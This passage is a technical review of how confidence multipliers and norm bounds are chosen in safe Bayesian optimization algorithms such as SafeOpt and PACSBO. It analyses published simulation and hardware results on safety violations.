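Using an upper bound on γ makes the multiplier slightly larger. Finding the most informative set of t inputs is computationally intractable, so the exact γ is usually unavailable. Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly choosing the input with the largest σ obtains at least 63% of the maximum information, so dividing the result by 0.63 gives an upper bound. If this procedure returned 7.4, the bound would be 11.7, and Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier would rise from 4.6 to 4.9.

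The published growth rates can't replace this calculation. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, the theorem shows that γₜ grows at most in proportion to (ln t)^(d+1), but it doesn't give the constant of proportionality. Fiedler and colleagues point out that control engineers need an actual number for a finite data set, which their formula computes from the kernel matrix of the measurements.

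### Covering every input at once

Making the guarantee hold at many inputs at once increases the multiplier β much less than one might infer from Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum simulation. They used β = 2, which they described as a guarantee for each state separately, and the theoretical values of the time were far larger.

Suppose the prediction errors at m inputs are independent and Gaussian with the stated standard deviations. For safety, only the lower edge of the band matters. The chance that the true values all lie above μ − 2σ is 0.977 to the power m, which falls quickly. The multiplier needed to keep the chance at 95% rises slowly:

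| Number of inputs m | Chance that β = 2 covers all of them | β needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 79% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10 billion | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 5.3 |

If the errors are independent, a band with β = 2 almost certainly fails somewhere on a large grid. But doubling β to 4 covers all of 1,000 inputs with a probability of about 97%, because Gaussian tails shrink so fast. Real errors at neighbouring inputs tend to occur together, so a fine grid behaves like fewer independent points and usually needs a smaller β than the table indicates.

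Covering all rounds as well costs somewhat more if the proof simply adds up the failure probabilities. For functions drawn from the Gaussian process prior on a finite set D, Srinivas and colleagues prove joint coverage with

β = √( 2 ln( |D| π²t² / (6δ) ) ),

where |D| is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this gives 6.3 in round 50. Applied to one round only, the same reasoning gives 4.8. Neither figure contains a norm bound, because the Bayesian interpretation assumes that the prior is correct.

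In optimization without safety constraints, even these values are higher than necessary. Srinivas and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds on 1,000 inputs with δ = 0.1, for which the formula reaches 6.9 by the last round. Their algorithm performed better when they divided the quantity under the square root by 5, which lowers the multiplier to 3.1. *Mastering the exploration-exploitation trade-off in Bayesian Optimization* (Candelieri, 2023) cites a similar complaint by Berk and colleagues, who call the regret bound "far larger than needed". These findings concern search speed, and we can learn little about safety from them. When the true function falls outside the confidence band, an ordinary optimizer wastes some experiments, but a safe explorer may break the machine.

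### The worst function and a typical one

The frequentist bounds must also hold for the worst-case function of norm B. Without noise, the error can reach Bσ(x) only if f is zero at every measured input and its whole norm comes from a bump at x. A function that reaches the bound at one input therefore has an error much smaller than the bound elsewhere, and any non-zero measurement rules out such a function.

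The data can sometimes lower the multiplier. If the measurements are noise-free, f is the sum of the posterior mean μ and an unknown remainder, and their squared norms add up to ‖f‖². The remainder's norm is therefore at most √(B² − ‖μ‖²), and this bound can replace B as the multiplier. In the running example without noise, a seed score of 1 gives ‖μ‖ = 1, so with B = 2 the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.73.

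Fiedler and colleagues looked for such slack in their own bound. In the tests with the correct kernel, the band contained the whole function in all 500,000 runs, even with δ = 0.1, which would have allowed thousands of failures. They then tried 20 multipliers between 2 and the formula's value for δ = 0.01. With the Matérn kernel, even β = 2 produced no failures. With the squared-exponential kernel, multipliers close to 2 failed in far more than 1% of the runs for the worst functions. For those functions, the smallest adequate β is between 2 and the formula's value of 4.45, so the formula is too large by a factor of at most 2.2.

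That estimate depends on how the researchers generated their test functions. Most were random sums of kernel functions. When Fiedler and colleagues combined functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, the resulting functions had the same norm but sharper turns, and small multipliers failed more often. They warn that random test functions can make a bound look more conservative than it is, because the functions that come closest to violating it may be hard to generate.

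The choice of functions mattered even more with a wrong kernel. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the sums of kernel bumps caused no failures, but 6 of the 50 functions built from the basis left the band in more than 1% of the runs at δ = 0.01. The formula also gave a smaller β in this case, 4.16 instead of 4.45, because a longer length scale assumes a smoother function, which leaves less to learn.

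Fiedler and colleagues offer a robust version of the theorem for wrong kernels, which adds a correction for the largest difference between the assumed and true kernels. The resulting band contained every function in every run, but its average width at δ = 0.01 was about 96. A function of norm 2 under a kernel with prior variance 1 always stays between −2 and 2, so the robust band added no information beyond the norm bound in this test.

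They also state that the original theorem holds unchanged when the length scale is too short. This seems too strong, since the norm of f can grow as the length scale shrinks. For example, a single kernel bump of length scale 0.5 on the real line has norm 1 under its own kernel and 1.36 under a kernel with length scale 0.2. The user therefore has to raise B. In this case, the conversion by Ziomek and colleagues described earlier limits the increase to a factor of at most 1.58.

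### Other kinds of noise

Some sensors occasionally produce errors so large that the noise isn't sub-Gaussian for any R, and the formulas above don't apply. In other systems the noise is sub-Gaussian but much stronger at some inputs than at others, so the single constant R has to be large enough for the noisiest input.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) handles unequal noise with an inequality that weights each measurement according to its noise variance, instead of treating every measurement as if it were as noisy as the worst one. Earlier inequalities of this type depended on the number of features in the kernel, which made them useless for kernels with infinitely many features. The new inequality removes that dependence and keeps an information term similar to ln det(I + K/λ). The paper uses it to bound regret and does not address safety constraints.

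Tokmak and colleagues take a more direct route with the sampling algorithm described earlier. If ε̄ₛ is the largest absolute value among the noise samples drawn in round s, the multiplier is

β = ‖f‖ + √( a/λ ) · √( ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ² ),

where a is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹ and is always below 1. With one function and the settings in their experiments, the algorithm needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in round 200, which costs little on a computer.

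This is the crude limit on N from before, with sampled bounds in place of the unknown noise. It doesn't account for most noise averaging out, so β grows roughly with √t instead of √γ. On the test problem with 50 measurements, the formula would give a β of about 16, compared with 5.5 to 6.4 from Abbasi-Yadkori's. The algorithm is therefore a poor choice when sub-Gaussian noise is a safe assumption. Its guarantee is also weaker in form, because the inner probability, 90% in the experiments, applies to each round and input separately, whereas the δ in the other bounds covers the whole run.

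Tokmak and colleagues compare their algorithm with a standard one on simulated noise that has heavy tails and grows with the distance from zero. Only the standard algorithm tried an unsafe input. But they had set R to 0.00001 for the standard algorithm, while the noise at input 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.22. No finite R is strictly correct for this noise, but a realistic value would have made the standard algorithm far more cautious. The comparison therefore shows the danger of understating the noise more clearly than the danger of heavy tails. In a second experiment, with Gaussian noise, the new algorithm tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

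### The norm bound remains

In Fiedler and colleagues' test, β is 4.45, of which 2 comes from the norm bound and 2.45 from noise. The noise part is now reasonably tight, and a user who knows R can compute it from the data. It also grows slowly with the number of measurements. Based on the kernel's spectrum, β would probably rise from 4.45 to about 6 with 5,000 measurements instead of 50.

The formula for β includes the norm bound B in full, and none of the improvements since 2010 reduces it. If the engineers on this test problem could have justified only B = 20, β would have been 22.45, and more data would not have lowered it. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this difficulty because they built the functions themselves and knew the norm was 2.

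Their control example depends on the same knowledge. A predictive controller had to stabilize a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction term, which a Gaussian process learned from 100 measurements. The resulting band left the controller much more room to move than a fixed worst-case limit on the friction, and the paper claims that the constraints are satisfied with probability at least 99.9%. But the researchers replaced the realistic friction curve from an earlier study with a random function of norm 2.

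The missing factor 1/√λ may also matter there. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so if λ was set to the noise variance, the factor is 100. The δ term alone would then add 3.7 to β instead of 0.04, and the band would need to be considerably wider to give 99.9% confidence.

In a tutorial example where the true norm is 2, Fiedler and colleagues set the bound B to 3 as a safety margin. On a real machine nobody knows the true norm, so engineers have to choose B from their knowledge of the machine's physics or estimate it from data.

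## Multipliers chosen by hand, and how they fare in tests

Most engineers avoid the norm bound B by setting β directly, usually to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used such a heuristic instead of a valid bound. They count the original 2015 experiments among these because the published description suggests a heuristic, though it omits the exact settings.

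The theorems do not support values this small. On the test problem with 50 measurements, the formula gave β = 4.45, and noise accounted for 2.45 of that. A hand-picked β of 4 would leave 1.55 for the norm of f, β = 3 would leave 0.55, and β = 2 would not cover the noise. The formula is somewhat conservative, so small values could still work, but they need a justification other than the theorems.

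### The published values and the reasons behind them

Fiedler and colleagues list β = 2 for the quadrotor flights and the simulated Mars rover. They list β = 3 for a tracking controller by Helwa, Heins and Schoellig (2019) and for GoSafe, a robot-learning algorithm by Baumann and colleagues (2021). They list β = 4 for GoSafeOpt, Sukhija and colleagues' (2023) extension of GoSafe. They attribute all these choices to theoretical bounds that were too conservative to use in an algorithm.

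Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) defend a fixed β in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, a study of robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires β to follow the theorem's schedule, but say earlier papers have shown that a fixed value is sufficient.

| β | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Berkenkamp and colleagues, quadrotor | Theoretical bounds too conservative, according to Fiedler and colleagues |
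| 2 | Berkenkamp and colleagues, pendulum | More learning from the same data |
| 2 (1.41 standard deviations) | Turchetta and colleagues, Mars rover | Safety at each step, because a joint guarantee would be too conservative |
| 2 | Koller and colleagues, multi-step planning | Precedent of the pendulum work |
| 2 | SafeOpt software library | Default setting |
| 3 | Helwa and colleagues; Baumann and colleagues | As for the quadrotor |
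| 4 | Sukhija and colleagues | As for the quadrotor |
| Fixed, "of sufficient magnitude" | Shinde and colleagues | Success of a fixed value in earlier papers |

Arguments for safety at each step rely on the normal distribution's familiar margin of two standard deviations. In the Bayesian interpretation, an input that passes the lower-bound test with β = 2 has at most a 2.3% probability of being unsafe. This holds even though the algorithm chooses its own inputs, because the posterior already accounts for all the data behind the choice. Adding up these probabilities over a run gives an upper limit on the expected number of unsafe trials, even if the errors at different inputs are dependent.

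| Standard deviations subtracted | Chance that one trial is unsafe, at most | Average unsafe trials in 30, at most | Average unsafe trials in 500, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 7.9% | 2.4 | 39 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The true averages should be lower, because many trials have a lower bound well above the threshold. Still, an engineer who trusted the prior and wanted to lose almost no drones would have little reason to stop at β = 2. By this argument, β = 3 might be enough for a short run and β = 4 for a long one. These figures all assume that the prior is correct, including its amplitude and length scale.

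The fact that an earlier paper used a multiplier is little evidence for it. Koller and colleagues, for example, took β = 2 from a paper that had chosen it to learn faster. Shinde and colleagues cite Turchetta and colleagues' rover paper and its 2019 successor. The simulated rover made no unsafe move, but a different terrain or prior amplitude could require a larger multiplier.

The earlier examples showed that a small β improves data efficiency, which explains why engineers want one. This gain is no evidence that a small β is safe.

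### Why engineers can't tune β by trial and error

Engineers normally find the right value for a setting by trying several, but with β they would learn that a value was too small when an experiment broke the machine. Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt's problem allows no tuning phase, since the safety constraint applies from the first trial.

If a harmless β is found by trial and error and SafeOpt is then run with it, they regard the whole procedure as a different algorithm. If β is chosen arbitrarily or from experience on other projects, they call the result a form of cautious Bayesian optimization, which no longer addresses the original problem with its hard constraint. For robots that can survive a few crashes, they recommend algorithms designed to take crashes into account.

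Engineers who adjust β in response to what they see during a run will also mostly lower it. They notice at once when β is too large, because the safe set stops growing, but when β is too small, exploration goes well until there is a violation.

Shinde and colleagues build this adjustment into their method. When the robot gets stuck, the algorithm can multiply β by 0.99 repeatedly until new states qualify as safe or β reaches a minimum. It can also report the lower value to a user, who decides before the robot moves. Lowering β from 2 to 1 takes 69 such reductions and raises the chance that a state exactly at the limit is unsafe from 2.3% to 15.9%.

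Lowering β can also make all unexplored states count as safe at once. In their simulated maps, a state is unsafe if its score exceeds 4, so the pessimistic estimate is μ(x) + βσ(x). Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior amplitude is 2.5. With β = 2, the pessimistic estimate far from all data is 5, and the algorithm rejects every unexplored state. After 23 reductions, β is 1.59 and the estimate is 3.97, so they all pass. Shinde and colleagues warn in a footnote that users must choose the kernel parameters so that distant, unexplored states count as unsafe. The minimum for β must satisfy the same condition, so the user has to choose it based on the prior amplitude.

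Tuning β in a simulator avoids the damage, but the chosen value carries over only if the real function is no rougher, relative to the kernel, than the simulated one. An engineer with a simulator that accurate could also use it to choose the controller directly.

### One hundred functions, ten thousand runs each

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a hand-picked β fails. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval [0, 1], using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. They generated them with the orthonormal-basis method, which had produced the hardest functions in their earlier tests. For each function, they set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below its mean, which made part of the interval unsafe, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope.

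They then ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, a million runs per setting. The first algorithm was the original SafeOpt with β = 2. The second, Real-β-SafeOpt, differs only in recomputing β every round from the formula in Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. The formula takes a failure probability, which they set to δ = 0.01, and a norm bound B. They tried three values of B: the correct value of 10, an underestimate of 2.5 and an overestimate of 20.

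| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a safety violation | The same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the function's value at the recommended input is above the threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance. It would be 100% if the algorithm always recommended the true maximum and 0% if it always recommended inputs at the threshold.

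With β = 2, about one run in 25 tried an unsafe input. On the worst function, 28.62% of 10,000 runs did, and chance can explain only about one percentage point of that figure. Fiedler and colleagues selected this function because it had so many violations, which is fair because the guarantee should hold for every function that meets the assumptions.

Violations also occurred on at least 14 of the 100 functions, since the average rate was 3.95% and no function's rate exceeded 28.62%. For B = 2.5, the same calculation gives at least seven.

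Using the more cautious B = 2.5 instead of β = 2 reduced the violations by a factor of 4.6 and left final performance unchanged. The only visible drawback was that slightly more runs never started, so β = 2 was a poor compromise on these functions.

How much more cautious it was depends on the noise constant R, which the paper doesn't give for this comparison. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. If R was 0.1 and λ was 0.01, the noise part of the formula was at least 3.0 and β was always above 5.5. In that case even a constant β of 4 would probably have failed often on the worst function. If R was 0.01, as in the paper's later simulations, β started near 2.9, and the result is little evidence about a constant β of 4. Either way, a multiplier well above 2 still failed in 13.38% of the runs on the worst function.

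With the correct norm bound B, there were no violations in a million runs, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed 100 failures on each function. But in 30.40% of the runs the algorithm never started exploring, and these runs were safe because it learned nothing beyond its starting points. When B was twice the true norm, this share rose to 68.34%.

The performance figures understate this problem, because a run stuck at its two starting points can still recommend one of them, which may already have a fairly high score. If the average performance of stuck runs was the same for B = 10 and B = 20, and likewise for the other runs, the table implies about 72% for stuck runs and 87% for the others. On this rough estimate, Real-β-SafeOpt does nearly as well as β = 2 when it explores, and most of its shortfall comes from stuck runs.

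Fiedler and colleagues consider a fair comparison of performance impossible, because a hand-picked β no longer addresses the problem of hard constraints. The table is still useful to an engineer who has to choose a setting. The correct B removes the violations, but nobody knows B on a real machine, and overestimating it by a factor of two or underestimating it by a factor of four has serious consequences. The table leaves out the settings between B = 2.5 and B = 10, where violations must become rare, and constant β values of 3 or 4. In the same comparison, a variant that relies on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit for safety, instead of β, had no violations and the best performance.

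A defender of β = 2 could object to the scale of the functions. The kernel's prior amplitude appears to be 1, while a function of norm 10 can be much larger. For example, three well-separated bumps of equal height have a combined norm of 10 if each is 5.8 high. Far from the data, β = 2 gives a band of only ±2 around zero, so such a function will exceed it. Many engineers rescale their scores before fitting the model. Dividing these scores by 5 would reduce the norm to 2, and far from the data the β = 2 band would then be as wide, in the original units, as the β = 10 band was before.

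This objection is sound, so the 3.95% isn't a general failure rate for β = 2. But the engineer has to choose the scale before the first experiment, when the only known scores come from the seed set. Guessing how widely the score varies in untested regions is much the same problem as choosing B.

### Checking the whole band

Fiedler and colleagues also tested separately for bound violations rather than safety violations. For each of 100 functions, again of norm 10, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random inputs. They then checked on a fine grid whether the band with β = 2 contained the entire function. The band failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

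A band with β = 2 can easily fail somewhere even when the prior is correct, so an average failure rate of 27% would not by itself discredit that choice. The spread between functions is more worrying. Failure rates can't be negative, so an average of 27% with a standard deviation of 39% means that the band failed on more than 80% of the data sets for at least one function, and it must have failed rarely for many others. An engineer with one machine doesn't know which kind of function that machine has, as in the earlier example of the warehouse of drones.

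The description of this test differs between versions of the paper. In the published version, the functions and the check covered the interval from 0 to 1, where the measurements lay. In the preprint by Fiedler and colleagues, which reports the same results, the check extended from −2 to 2, with measurements only between 0 and 1. If the preprint is right, some of the failures may have occurred far from any data, where the values of a function of norm 10 can easily exceed ±2. Those failures would be less relevant to the inputs that SafeOpt is likely to try.

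Even in the published description, the test uses 100 measurements spread over the whole interval, while a SafeOpt run takes only a few, all inside the safe set. The extra data and wider coverage should make the band more reliable, but the test also counts errors at inputs SafeOpt would never choose, which may be why bound violations were about seven times as common as safety violations.

### The rigorous formula with the wrong length scale

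The dependence on the kernel remains when the formula replaces β = 2. Fiedler and colleagues ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long. They set B = 10, which was the true norm under the correct kernel, and δ = 0.01. They again did 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run.

They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These numbers contradict each other, because the average over all functions can't be higher than the rate on the worst one. The discrepancy appears, unexplained, in both the preprint and the published version. Both rates are more than nine times the permitted 1%, so the qualitative conclusion holds whichever number is wrong.

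The result fits the earlier analysis of length scales. B = 10 was probably too low for the longer length scale, and the narrower confidence band near the data let the algorithm take larger steps while its formula still appeared to satisfy the theorem.

With a length scale five times too short, performance fell more than with the long one, but the researchers mention no violations. A third test used a squared-exponential kernel with the correct length scale for functions that came from a Matérn kernel. Performance hardly changed, although the theorem doesn't cover functions that rough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel. An engineer who wants to make a hand-picked β safer might therefore do better to shorten an uncertain length scale than to worry about the kernel's exact form.

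### An experiment in which β hardly mattered

One published comparison seems to contradict this. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, tried β = 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a simulated human hand and got similar results with every value. If anything, safety became slightly worse as β increased.

The hand has 55 muscles and must turn a bottle upright and hold it there. The controller is a table of 3,575 numbers that converts 65 observations into muscle commands. Wei and colleagues used recorded muscle activity to find five common patterns of activation, which reduced the search to 325 numbers. They measured safety by the speed at which a dropped bottle landed and set the limit at the average for random controllers, which means many of them would pass.

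Their algorithm, HDSafeBO, uses β in the opposite way from SafeOpt. It accepts an input if the upper confidence bound clears the threshold,

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0,

so a larger β makes it less cautious. With β = 0 it accepts every input whose predicted score is safe. With β = 16 it accepts almost anything. The comparison therefore covers a range from neutral to extremely optimistic and includes no setting as cautious as SafeOpt with β = 1.

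The guarantee is correspondingly weak. If the prior is correct, each input that passes is safe with probability at least 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This minimum is 50% for β = 0, 2.3% for β = 2, and 0.003% for β = 4. Wei and colleagues used β = 2 in all their main experiments. They state that the upper bound is suitable only if the required probability of safety is below one half, and that the algorithm should otherwise use the lower bound.

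This explains why safety didn't improve with β, but not why it changed so little. One likely reason is that another part of the algorithm limits the search. HDSafeBO considers only inputs inside a box around the best safe input found so far. It doubles the side of the box after repeated successes and halves it after repeated failures, and it counts any round with an unsafe trial as a failure. When Wei and colleagues removed the box, both safety and performance got worse.

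Another likely reason is that the test on the upper bound rarely rejects anything once β reaches 2. In a space of 325 dimensions, a few hundred measurements leave most inputs far from all data. Suppose σ(x) is still 90% of the prior amplitude s at a typical candidate. The measurements then explain only 19% of the variance, so the predicted means have a standard deviation of about 0.44s. With β = 2, the test rejects an input only if its predicted mean is more than 1.8s below the threshold. If the threshold is at the prior mean, that is about four standard deviations, so raising β to 16 can't make much difference. With β = 0, the test rejects about half the inputs, but the predictions it uses contain little information.

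Wei and colleagues found that removing the safety test led to more unsafe trials in the early rounds. This would be a little surprising if the test rarely rejected anything, so the second explanation may not apply throughout the run.

SafeOpt would behave very differently over the same range of values, since β = 10 already prevented any exploration in the earlier one-measurement example. Wei and colleagues tested SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions, and it couldn't expand beyond its initial points. HDSafeBO made progress on the same problem, but about 19% of its samples were unsafe.

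### What clean hardware runs show

Hardware experiments with hand-picked multipliers have often succeeded, and Fiedler and colleagues accept on this basis that a fixed β can be a useful heuristic. How strongly such successes support a particular β depends on the number of independent runs. If each run has a violation with probability p, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence solves

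(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

| Clean independent runs | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The quadrotor experiment was a single run of 30 flights. Supporting a failure probability of at most 1% per run for that drone would have taken 299 runs without a failure, or nearly 9,000 flights. Nobody is likely to do this on hardware, so the best evidence on failure rates comes from simulation.

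Counting each flight as a separate test gives a more favourable figure of 9.5% per flight, but the flights aren't independent. The algorithm chooses each one from earlier results, and most of the risk is in the flights that extend the safe set. Once the algorithm has settled near a good controller, further clean flights increase n without testing β. In the spinal stimulation trial with StageOpt, 564 clean trials would give a rate of at most 0.5% per trial. But the physicians believed the algorithm had found the entire safe region after 300 to 400 trials, so the later ones carried little risk.

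Pooling runs from different laboratories gives a larger n, but the result is an average over machines. If ten laboratories each ran SafeOpt once with β = 2 on functions like those in the simulations, the probability that all ten runs were clean would be 67%. On the worst function, however, a single run would be clean only 71% of the time, so a string of published successes is compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four on some machines.

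The published record may also be selective. A team whose robot crashes in the first run because β was too small can choose a larger β and start again, and its paper may describe only the final run.

A low number of violations can have causes other than the multiplier. Wei and colleagues used HDSafeBO to choose spinal stimulation settings for a paraplegic patient over one month. Three of the 441 settings it recommended were unsafe according to the patient's and therapists' ratings. These caused large leg movements but no pain or injury. The violation rate was 0.7%, with an upper limit of about 1.8% if the trials are treated as independent.

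Yet the algorithm was using the optimistic rule, whose guarantee with β = 2 allows almost every trial to be unsafe, so a cautious multiplier can't explain the safety record. More plausibly, the trials were safe because the researchers had restricted the search to electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience and had started with 132 settings typical of normal therapy. Wei and colleagues warn that the method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

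The same explanation could apply to a SafeOpt run with no safety violations if engineers have already excluded most of the dangerous settings from the search. It applies less to the quadrotor, because Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included gains that would certainly crash the drone. Their single run is therefore a harder test of β = 2 than you would expect from its length.

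## Estimating the norm bound from data

Since β contains B in full, a B that is too low leads to safety violations, and one that is too high can stop exploration. Several recent methods estimate B from measurements so that engineers don't have to guess it, but these methods need other assumptions.

### Why B is hard to supply

For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the penalty on size and slope described earlier has an exact formula. On an interval from a to b,

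‖f‖² = ½ [ f(a)² + f(b)² ] + ½ ∫ f² + ½ ∫ (f′)².

If an engineer knows that the score stays between −1 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 5, then on an interval of length 1 the squared norm is at most 1 + 0.5 + 12.5 = 14, so B = 3.75 is valid. But this kernel models f as very jagged, so each measurement provides little information. For smoother kernels, the norm also depends on higher derivatives, which engineers rarely know.

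*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives exact norms for several functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The kernels are Matérn kernels in order of increasing smoothness, starting with the kernel above.

| Function | Matérn 0 | Matérn 1 | Matérn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
| x² | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
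| sin(2πx) | 4.50 | 21.19 | 64.69 |

The absolute value of x stays between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, but its single kink makes its norm infinite under the smoother kernels. A controller's score could have such a kink at the setting where a motor reaches its torque limit.

Finite data can prove that the norm bound B is too small, but not that it is large enough. Without noise, the posterior mean μ is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, so ‖f‖ is at least ‖μ‖. Suppose that the kernel is squared-exponential with s = ℓ = 1, and that trials at x = 0 and x = 1 both return a score of 1. Then ‖μ‖ = 1.12. But a function that passes through the same two points and has a narrow spike down to −0.9 halfway between them has a norm of at least 11.5, and a deeper or narrower spike would make the norm larger still.

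### How PACSBO estimates the bound

PACSBO, the algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues, gets an upper bound by assuming something about the functions that could have produced the data. It recomputes B in every round:

1. It calculates ‖μ‖ and a measure of how densely the measurements cover the domain, the reciprocal of the integral of σ²(x).
2. A neural network takes the history of both numbers and predicts ‖f‖. The researchers train it on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions whose norms they know, so it learns how far ‖μ‖ tends to fall short at a given density.
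3. The algorithm generates q random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, and calculates their norms.
4. It accepts the network's prediction as B if the prediction is at least the average of these norms plus a margin w. Otherwise it generates more functions, which reduces w, and eventually multiplies B by a safety factor.

Each random function is a sum of N̂ kernel bumps, with N̂ = 100 in the experiments. With n measurements, n of the bumps sit at the measured inputs, and the algorithm chooses their heights to match the data. The others have random positions in the domain and random heights between −ᾱ and ᾱ, where the user sets ᾱ. The margin is

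w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2q) ),

where δ is the failure probability for this step. For q = 5,000 and δ = 0.1, it is 1.7% of the range. In an example with a true norm of 1, PACSBO required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

"Probably approximately correct" is a term from learning theory for results that hold with high probability up to a stated error. Under the theorem, B ≥ ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions have a norm of at least ‖f‖ on average. Here δ accounts only for the chance that the q functions drawn have an unrepresentative average, because the theorem assumes that f is no rougher than the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially if f has a very large norm, there are few measurements and ᾱ is too small. The theorem covers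 only the norm bound, and they leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

A short calculation shows how much of the bound comes from the data. Without noise, the squared norm of each random function is ‖μ‖² plus the squared norm of a random remainder, by the same rule that applied to f earlier. For a kernel with prior variance 1, the average squared norm is therefore

‖μ‖² + (N̂ − n) · (ᾱ²/3) · (average of σ² over the domain).

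The first term comes from the measured scores. The second term allows for spikes that the measurements missed and shrinks as they cover more of the domain, but the user sets its scale through ᾱ and N̂. With the experimental settings and no data, the average squared norm is 100/3, which corresponds to a norm of about 5.8.

In one test on a function of norm 2, the researchers deliberately set ᾱ = 0.04, which lowers that figure to 0.23. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe inputs, while PACSBO stayed safe. This success doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem's assumption was badly wrong at the start of the run. Tokmak and colleagues note that an accurate network can still give a reasonable estimate when ᾱ is too small, but that the formal bound then means little.

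### A separate bound for each region

PACSBO computes B for three nested regions: the convex hull of the measured inputs (in one dimension, the interval between the outermost ones), that hull enlarged by 10%, and the whole domain. It applies SafeOpt's selection rule in each region, then evaluates the most uncertain of the three candidates. β can therefore differ between regions, unlike in the formulas so far.

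Restricting a function to a smaller region never raises its norm and often lowers it a lot. Suppose the score is 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.9 and then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. The formula for the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) gives a norm of 4.6 on the whole interval but only 1.2 on the plateau. An algorithm given the local norm could use a bound almost four times smaller on the plateau and so explore it less cautiously.

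*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, the 2025 successor to PACSBO, gives an example of why the steep part is often in the unsafe region. A controller setting determines the factor a that multiplies a deviation from the target at each step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001.

The local bound is least reliable at the edge of the explored region. If the measurements on the plateau reach x = 0.88, the enlarged hull extends to 0.924 and includes the start of the cliff. The true norm there is 2.4, twice its value on the plateau, but every measurement so far has returned exactly 1. Only the random functions can make B large enough, and they contain no information about the cliff.

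### The 2025 successor

The newer algorithm replaces the average norm with a high percentile. It generates m random functions, sorts them by norm, discards the r largest as outliers and uses the largest remaining norm as B. If the neural network predicts a higher value, the algorithm uses that instead. The number r is the largest for which

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ,

where γ and κ are probabilities that the user chooses. (This γ is unrelated to the information gain.) In the experiments m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, which gives r = 78, so B is the 922nd smallest norm.

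The theorem assumes that ‖f‖ and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, with confidence at least 1 − κ, the probability that B ≥ ‖f‖ is at least 1 − γ. κ limits the chance that the 1,000 draws were unrepresentative, and γ limits the chance that one more draw, the real function, has a norm above B. A second theorem combines this result with the noise bound to show that all trials in the run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ).

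That probability is 0.891 with the experimental settings and δ = 0.01, so the guarantee is consistent with a violation in nearly 11% of runs. A stricter guarantee needs little extra computation. For γ = 0.005, about 1,300 random functions are enough, though B then has to be close to the largest norm among them.

The paper acknowledges that its assumption "implies a sampling oracle" for nature's distribution, and that its setting is essentially Bayesian. In the earlier drone warehouse example, the guarantee would therefore limit only the average failure rate, and only if the random functions resembled the drones' score functions.

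The extension from one round to all rounds looks doubtful. The proof keeps the smaller of the new estimate and the previous one, so B can only fall. Every new estimate is another chance for B to be too low, and keeping the smallest one preserves any such error. If later measurements reveal a steep stretch and ‖μ‖ exceeds B, the rule still keeps the old value, even though with noise-free data this would show that the old value is too low.

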